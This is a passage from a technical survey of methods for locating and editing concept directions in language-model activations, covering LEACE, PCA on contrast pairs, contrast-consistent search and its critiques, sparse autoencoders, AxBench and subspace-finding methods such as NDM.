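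Mean projection, a common form of steering, suppresses a concept by removing the component of the activations along the difference between the class means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that it is identical to LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Whitening leaves such activations unchanged, so LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection. When the activations have strong correlations, mean projection still equalises the class means but changes the activations more than necessary.

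The same work extends LEACE from erasing a concept to switching its two values. Steering can do this by subtracting the component along the mean difference twice, which reflects the activation to the other side. LEACE-Switch also doubles the amount that LEACE subtracts:

$$r(x) = x - 2\,W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

This reverses the sign of the covariance between the activations and the labels, and Gaintseva and colleagues prove that no smaller edit of the form $Px+b$ does so. In the two-coordinate example, steering maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_1,x_2)$, and LEACE-Switch maps it to $(1.6\,x_2 - x_1,\ x_2)$. Both swap the class means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. But steering also changes the covariance of the two coordinates within each class from 0.8 to −0.8, so the switched activations match neither original class. LEACE-Switch keeps the covariance at 0.8 and gives each class exactly the other's original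 distribution.

LEACE-Switch assumes that every input has one of the two values and that we want to switch all of them. This suits formal versus informal style, but not turning cats into dogs in a collection that also contains cars. Gaintseva and colleagues propose a more general method, MidSteer, which allows inputs that have neither value and can change one concept into the other without also doing the reverse. They report that both methods switched concepts more reliably than ordinary steering in language models and image generators.

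## Finding a direction from variance or from contrast pairs

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE need a class label for every training example, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) uses only how the activations vary. PCA finds a concept if the concept is the main source of variation in the data, and researchers can arrange this by comparing inputs that differ in little besides the concept.

### What principal components maximise

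The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. The variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, u$, where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the total covariance. The first component is therefore the eigenvector of $\Sigma_{xx}$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later component is the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

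The concept contributes to this variance, but so does everything else. For two equally frequent classes with within-class covariance $\Sigma$ and mean difference $\delta$,

$$u^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, u = u^\top \Sigma\, u + \tfrac{1}{4}(u \cdot \delta)^2$$

PCA maximises the sum, so a direction can come first because of either term.

In the two-coordinate example, the total covariance has eigenvalues of about 2.44 and 0.56. The first component is $(0.87, 0.48)$, which lies 29 degrees from the mean difference. It tilts towards the diagonal $(1,1)$, along which the noise is largest. The best classifier's weights, $(1,-0.8)$, tilt away from that diagonal and lie 68 degrees from the first component.

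Along the first component, the class means lie 0.87 from zero and each class has a standard deviation of 1.30, so a cut-off at zero is 75% accurate. Using the first coordinate alone is 84.1% accurate. Removing the first component leaves the direction $(-0.48, 0.87)$, where the class means lie 0.48 from zero and each class has a standard deviation of 0.57, so a new probe is 80% accurate. The second component has less than a quarter of the variance of the first but predicts the concept better.

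PCA would do well here if the classes were further apart. With means at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, the first component would lie only 5 degrees from the mean difference. The result also depends on the units. If we tripled the scale of the second coordinate in the original example, the first component would lie 73 degrees from the mean difference and be only 54% accurate. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so there is no unique first component.

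### Differences between paired words

Pairing inputs makes the concept account for a larger share of the variance. Suppose each activation in the example has a partner from the other class, and the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the noise and doubles the distance of each class mean from zero. The first component of these differences lies about 2 degrees from the mean difference. If the noise in the partners were uncorrelated, the angle would be 19 degrees.

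Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* to find a gender direction in word vectors trained on Google News. A single pair can be unreliable because words like "man" have other uses, in this case as an exclamation and a verb, so they combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, and classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. "She" and "he" gave 92% accuracy, but "Mary" and "John" gave only 75%.

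For each pair, they subtracted the average of its two vectors. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two words in pair $i$, this leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, and PCA then uses the matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i\, d_i^\top$$

The first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences. For ten random vectors, the explained variance would fall much more gradually from one component to the next.

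Bolukbasi and colleagues removed this component from words that are not gendered by definition, and made each of these words equally similar to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 strongest analogies to "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before the change, and 6% after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

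Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and measured bias by projecting the original vectors onto the difference between "he" and "she". When they grouped the edited vectors into two clusters, the clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

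The clustering result matters more for linear methods because the boundary between two such clusters is flat, so a linear classifier could separate these words at least as well. This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the direction from words such as "mother" and "father" but removed it from words such as "nurse" and "captain". For the second group, the mean difference between the two classes may point in another direction.

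### Representation engineering and the sign of a difference

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to the activations of language models. They gave the model pairs of texts that were similar except for the target concept, subtracted one text's activations from the other's, and used the first principal component of the differences as the concept's direction. A new activation's score for the concept is its dot product with this direction. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a typical prompt is an instruction to consider the amount of some concept in a text, and it ends where the model would state the amount.

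This can fail because PCA programs usually subtract the average of the data first. If every difference runs from the example without the concept to the one with it, that average is the mean difference, and subtracting it leaves only noise. In the two-coordinate example, the first component would then be the diagonal $(1,1)$, 45 degrees from the mean difference. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem for what they call functions, meaning things a model does, by reversing the sign of every second difference. The steering software described in *EasySteer* (2025) can instead centre each pair on its own average, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

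PCA also can't determine which end of the direction corresponds to the positive examples, since the data has the same variance along $u$ and $-u$. *EasySteer* resolves this by comparing the average scores of the positive and negative examples, which requires knowing which examples are positive. With that information for every pair, one could compute the mean difference instead, so PCA on such pairs is unsupervised only in a narrow sense.

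Bolukbasi and colleagues did not need such labels to find their direction, because swapping "she" and "he" would not change the matrix $C$. They supervised the method by choosing ten pairs that differ mainly in gender.

### Contrast-consistent search

For some concepts, a researcher can construct pairs without knowing which member has which value of the concept. Someone who cannot answer a yes–no question can still write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and one of the two texts must be correct. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use such pairs to look for a direction that represents truth, a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They want to find out what a model represents as true even when its output is false or people can't check the answer.

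The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are correct. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A simple model shows what remains. Suppose that the "Yes" text has the activation $c + a + st$ and the "No" text $c - a - st$, where $c$ is the shared content, $a$ represents the last word, $t$ represents truth, and $s$ is 1 if the correct answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no. If a proportion $p$ of the correct answers are yes, the difference between the two texts after normalisation is

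$$2\big(s - (2p-1)\big)\,t$$

When half the correct answers are yes and half are no, the difference no longer contains $a$ and equals $2t$ or $-2t$. If every correct answer is yes, the difference is zero, because the normalisation removes the effect of truth along with that of the last word. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets.

CCS then trains a linear probe that assigns each text a probability of being true. Let $p^+$ be the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the one for the "No" text. The loss for each pair is

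$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero if at least one of them is zero. Each term alone allows a useless solution, but together they rule out both:

| $p^+$ and $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
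| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. The loss is the same if true and false swap places, so identifying which side means "true" requires one more piece of information. In their tests, Burns and colleagues report results for whichever assignment is more accurate. They also describe how to choose the assignment without labels, using combinations of statements.

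They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. For comparison, they took the model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up half the time, the first principal component of the normalised differences, and a logistic classifier trained with labels:

| | Model's answers | First component | CCS | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
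| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four points more accurate than the models' own answers but 12.5 points less accurate than the classifier trained with labels. A direction that CCS learned from one dataset often worked on others. For instance, the direction learned from Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other tasks.

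Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may be evidence that CCS can find what a model represents as true when its output is false, but correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate mistakes. The result also depended on which activations they used. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, which produces the answer, the wrong answers lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%.

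### Arbitrary features have the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes–no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. Let $h$ be such a property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a consistency loss of zero, because the probabilities add up to 1, and a confidence loss of zero, because one of them is always zero. Its answer to each question is $h$, whether or not $h$ is related to truth.

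Their second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired set of answers with exactly the same loss, provided the confidence loss is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For each question where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. These replacements change neither the consistency loss nor the corrected confidence loss.

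The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Linearity is a weak restriction when there are more coordinates than training texts, because a linear probe can then usually fit any labelling with equal numbers of each answer. The probe CCS finds therefore depends on which solution training reaches most easily.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. In one experiment, they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and recorded the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. PCA and clustering then mostly separated the reviews by the added word, and did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. CCS also found the random words in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights.

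For this to happen, the model's activations must depend on the combination of the added word and the answer. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so the effect of the word alone should cancel in the difference. In a second experiment, a character called Alice stated whether she thought the review was positive, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The same explanation may apply here. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may represent what Alice believes, or only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

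In a third experiment, Alice stated no opinion about the final text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her identifying topics correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. PCA and clustering stayed accurate, so they are not always more likely than CCS to find the wrong feature. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

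Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a language model is likely to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, since this helps it predict what they write. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many such features would be prominent enough for CCS to find. The experiments with added text are also artificial, so they don't show how often ordinary data contain a stronger feature than truth.

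### What the two losses contribute, and proposed repairs

The small gap between CCS and PCA in the original results had already raised doubts about the consistency loss. Scott Emmons calculated that the first principal component was 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

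Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses separately on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Preventing the useless solution in other ways did not make up for the missing confidence loss, so that loss must do more than prevent it. They found that it also moves the probe towards directions of high variance. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, all the probabilities are close to 0.5 and so are trivially consistent.

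Variance is only a rough guide, however. Using activations from the full stop at the end of each statement, Schouten and Bloem compared CCS with the first five principal components of the differences:

| | First component | Best of the first five | CCS, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

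CCS clearly outperformed the first principal component here, so the two methods are less alike than the earlier results suggest. PCA did isolate truth in these datasets, but we would need some labels to know which component to use.

Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to variance. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the normalised activations of a pair, a good direction $u$ should give them scores with opposite signs, so the product of the scores should be negative. One version of their method minimises

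$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot x^+)(u \cdot x^-)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot x)^2\big]}$$

where the average in the denominator includes both members of every pair. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights as it does in CCS. In the two-coordinate example, the solution is $(1,-0.8)$, the weights of the best classifier. It is enough to know that the two members of each pair belong to opposite classes, provided that their noise has the same correlation in every direction. PCA on the differences instead approaches the mean difference as the pairs become more alike. Pairs can therefore lead to either of the two candidates for "the concept direction", depending on whether we divide by the variance.

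A closely related version that doesn't divide by the variance performed about as well as CCS on the nine datasets. It also produces a ranked list of directions, which can reveal that the pairs differ in more than one way. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, CCS was 59% accurate on average. The top direction represented whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

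Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to remove distracting features before training the probe by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If one cluster contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, this removes the difference between the words the same way CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". The method improved both CCS and PCA in several tests, but it can only remove a distracting feature if the clusters separate the activations by that feature.

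### Comparisons on newer models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with another method that needs no labels. That method searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, rather than for a direction. It was 77% accurate on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca, a dataset for comparing responses. CCS reached 67%, 63% and 53%. These CCS figures are the best across all layers, and choosing the best layer requires labels, so they probably overstate what CCS could achieve without labels.

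In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on the 2024 Llama 3.1 models. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features are less prominent in the models' activations.

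They also tested the methods on LIAR, a dataset of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which already contained a competing feature. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. The same was true when the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate, except for methods that combined many principal components. This is stronger evidence than the banana and shed experiments that a prominent feature can displace truth in realistic data.

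The formula for normalised differences implies that CCS and PCA should fail if all the training examples have the same answer. They did perform significantly worse than on balanced data when every solution in the training data was correct, but they performed as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The simple model behind the formula must therefore leave something out, such as variation in how strongly the activations represent truth.

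In another test, the methods were used to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on these data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, deciding whether one number is larger than another, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Labels from an easy task can be more useful than unlabelled examples of the right task, but they are not always.

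Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all the methods without labels for the task gave the value judgements scores almost as extreme as those for the mathematics problems. For CCS, one reason is that its confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities for every pair, including pairs where neither text is true or false.

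## Dividing the whole activation space without labels

Methods that use contrast pairs start from a chosen concept. The methods in this section instead take activations on ordinary text and divide the whole space into directions or subspaces. Researchers then work out which of these, if any, correspond to a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary contains many more directions than the activation has coordinates. The encoder computes a weight for each direction, called a latent, and the decoder adds up the weighted directions:

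$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero, so most latents are zero for any given input. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions $d_i$ together to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of latents that aren't zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

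Each latent has two vectors: the encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and the decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. It uses the decoder directions to represent concepts, because weights that detect a signal well may also reflect other things. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier weights and the mean difference differ for the same reason.

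Since training uses no labels, someone has to match the latents to concepts afterwards. Usually, a language model is given the texts on which a latent is most active and asked to describe it. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for many autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which users had labelled with tags. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They then matched latents to tags using a score that rises as a latent finds more of the tagged posts and raises fewer false alarms. This method needs labels, as a probe does, but uses them only to choose among directions the autoencoder has already learned.

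### Why one concept may need many latents

The sparsity penalty can split a concept among several latents even when the concept occupies a small subspace. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring in a plane. Latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. If the three are 120 degrees apart and one points at Monday, Monday needs one active latent and each of the other days needs two, for a total of 13 across the seven days. With a separate direction for each day, the total is only seven. The penalty therefore favours seven directions, even though the ring lies in a two-dimensional plane.

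*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an autoencoder can represent such a shape. It can use a compact group of directions whose span contains the whole shape, or many directions that each cover a small region of it. Either way, the concept subspace is the span of several dictionary directions, and a standard autoencoder doesn't show which ones belong together.

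*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) changes the design to avoid this. Its dictionary consists of blocks of directions, and only the few blocks with the largest contributions are active for each input. Using several directions within a block doesn't increase the number of active blocks, so there is no longer a reason to split the ring. The paper proves that a single block can contain a multidimensional feature if the block is wide enough.

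### Finding the rings of days, months and years

Engels and colleagues recovered the groups from a standard autoencoder by clustering the directions in its dictionary. Directions that cover neighbouring parts of the same small subspace tend to have high cosine similarity. In the simplest version, they connected every pair of directions whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one cluster and plotted the result along its principal components.

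In layer 7 of GPT-2, this revealed separate rings for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B had rings for days and months. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first component reflected the overall intensity of the representation.

To search 1,000 clusters automatically, Engels and colleagues tested whether each two-dimensional cloud of points was more than a combination of two one-dimensional features. The test looks for a rotation that makes the two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or one that leaves a coordinate near zero for most inputs. A cloud scores highly if neither rotation exists. The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. With another way of combining the two criteria,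 the months ranked 105th. The ranking therefore shortens the search, but someone still has to look at the plots. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable clusters. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

Finding a ring does not establish that the model uses it. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 both have the ring, but on 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral answered 31 correctly and GPT-2 only 8. To test whether Mistral uses its ring, Engels and colleagues moved activations to another day's position on it and replaced everything outside its plane with an average. They then subtracted the model's score for the answer implied by the new day from its score for the original answer, so a negative difference means the model prefers the new answer. At layer 8, the average difference was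 −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted using labels. At layer 6, the same two planes gave −2.32 and 0.03. The autoencoder's plane was therefore slightly less effective at its own layer but much more robust to the change of layer. Engels and colleagues still used labels to locate the days within it.

They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards the next day, which suggests a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues looked for activations between the days in excerpts from web pages. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average, compared with 0.90 between adjacent days. Despite this wide scatter, the activations did not systematically fill the gaps between the days. If the model has seven separate states, one latent per day describes them well, but a researcher who wants the subspace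 for "day of the week" still has to collect all seven latents.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with supervised directions on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published descriptions of an autoencoder's latents. A language model generated texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models supplied ordinary texts for comparison. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

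In the steering task, they added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model responded to an instruction. Another language model rated the response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

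| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent, matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Much of the autoencoders' poor detection came from inaccurate descriptions of their latents. Using the 144 labelled examples to choose the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so the texts were easy to classify and the improved score is weak evidence that the latent represents the concept. Choosing latents this way also made steering slightly worse.

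The probe was as good as the mean difference at detection but less than half as good at steering, as the two-coordinate example suggests. All the directions in the table were far less effective at steering than asking the model to mention the concept. Wu and colleagues came closer with ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering and scored 0.543.

Later work suggests that the choice of latents was part of the problem with steering too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to features of the input from latents that affect the output, and proposes a way to find the ones that steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen included a similar measure in their matching procedure. On Gemma-2-9B, the latents they selected steered less well than prompting but about as well as the AxBench figures for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of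 additional weights and averaged 0.615.

However, the two tests measure different things, because AxBench started from 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but there may be no such latent for a particular concept. Combining latents may help in that case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining latents with similar representations, as we would expect if a concept is spread over several latents.

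### From independent directions to independent subspaces

A sparse autoencoder needs a large dictionary and separate training for each layer. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, use independent component analysis, an older and more compact method that looks for directions along which the data are least Gaussian. They reason that an interpretable direction often responds to only a few tokens, which makes its distribution less Gaussian than that of a random direction. They report finding interpretable directions with this method in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

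In the two-coordinate example, this method works better than PCA. The least Gaussian score is $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, because it separates the two classes furthest relative to their spread. This is also the best classifier's score, so the method would find the classifier's weights without labels. A language model's activations have many non-Gaussian directions, and someone would still have to work out which one represents the concept.

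Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible. Their method, neighbour distance minimization (NDM), relies on an argument about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't all at right angles.

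Two features with overlapping directions interfere when both are active. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition requires features to be sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Huang and Hahn argue that it may matter more that features are mutually exclusive. The previous word in a text can't be both "the" and "under", so letting the directions for these words overlap does little harm. But every word also has a position in the text, so the directions for words should not overlap with those for positions. If features form groups like these, where at most one feature in each group is active and the groups are independent, each group should have its own subspace at right angles to the others.

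### Forty features in twelve dimensions

To test this prediction, they trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group was inactive a quarter of the time, and otherwise one random feature in it had a value between 0 and 1. After training, the network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance. Each group occupied five dimensions, and its directions overlapped with each other but were at right angles to those of the other group. This separation was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

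In this network, the columns of $W$ reveal the subspaces. NDM has to find them from the activations $h$ alone. It trains a matrix $R$ that rotates or reflects the activations, and then divides the resulting coordinates into blocks, one for each subspace. Writing $(Rh)^{(s)}$ for block $s$, it minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m \neq n}\ \big\|(Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_m)^{(s)}\big\|$$

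Four points are enough to see why this can work. Suppose two independent variables each have the value 1 or −1, and each has its own coordinate, so the activations are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Along either coordinate, every point shares its value with another point, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values along each new axis are $\sqrt{2}$, 0, 0 and $-\sqrt{2}$, so two points are at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from their nearest neighbour. The loss rises from 0 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. PCA can't distinguish the two sets of axes, because the variance is 1 in every direction.

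The loss is also related to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Nearest-neighbour distances can be used to estimate entropy, or how spread out a distribution is. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks reduces the information they share. In the four-point example, the two coordinates share no information with the original axes. With the rotated axes, each coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair still has 2, so they share $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit. For Gaussian data, the least dependent perpendicular axes are the principal components, so NDM can improve on PCA only if the data aren't Gaussian.

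The size of each subspace is not known in advance, so NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size and trains $R$ for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides each estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result exceeds a threshold, NDM merges the two blocks and continues training with the merged block. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

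In the 12-dimensional example, the method started with six blocks of two dimensions. After 60,000 training steps, each block depended on only one group of features, and merging produced one six-dimensional subspace for each group. The method also found the right number of subspaces in a network with four groups. There, the normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 between blocks that represented the same group, and below 0.03 for all other pairs. The results were close but imperfect for networks with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64. Huang and Hahn attribute the errors mainly to the training of $R$, which sometimes stops at a poor solution. Even in the small networks, they occasionally had to mix random pairs of blocks to avoid this.

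### Testing the subspaces in GPT-2

Language models have no known list of features to compare with, so Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier studies had traced through GPT-2 Small. These include the previous token in layer 4, the name and position of a sentence's subject in layer 8, and the last two digits of a year in layer 9. Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one subspace with those from an input where that information was different, and measured how much the output changed.

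If one subspace represents the information, replacing its contents should have a large effect and replacing the others' should have almost none. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all the subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace out of many has all of it. They considered a value above 0.6 satisfactory. Larger subspaces tend to have larger effects, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. These are the averages over the five tests:

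| | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clustered autoencoder directions | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random subspaces | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The clustered directions come from an adapted version of Engels and colleagues' procedure. NDM was clearly better overall, but the two methods were almost equal before adjusting for size. The concentration of the clustered directions may therefore come partly from a few large subspaces. The comparison also favours NDM, because NDM's figures are for the settings that did best on these same tests.

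To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took one token's activation and searched about a million others for those that were similar within that subspace. For one occurrence of the token "a" in layer 4, the matches in one subspace were other occurrences of "a". In a second subspace they were tokens that also followed "under", in a third they were tokens at about the same position in their texts, and in a fourth they were tokens from texts about licences and permission. Each of these four subspaces represented the same kind of information for other tokens too, so it behaved like a variable that takes different values. The meaning of some other subspaces changed with the context.

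### Knowledge from memory and knowledge from the prompt

Larger models have fewer well-understood mechanisms to test against, so Huang and Hahn used a prompt that puts two known mechanisms in conflict. In the prompt, Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model has to complete a later sentence about his prize. It can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Replacing Planck's name with an invented one throughout the prompt prevents recall but still allows copying. Replacing only the first mention makes copying difficult, because the name in the last sentence no longer matches the earlier one.

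On more than 500 such prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the answer about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the contents of a 256-dimensional subspace with its contents from the prompts that used the invented name throughout, the model copied every time, as it did when they replaced all 1,536 dimensions. Using the subspace's contents from the prompts that changed only the first mention did not make the model recall the answer more often. The subspace was therefore important for recalling knowledge but apparently not for copying. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern.

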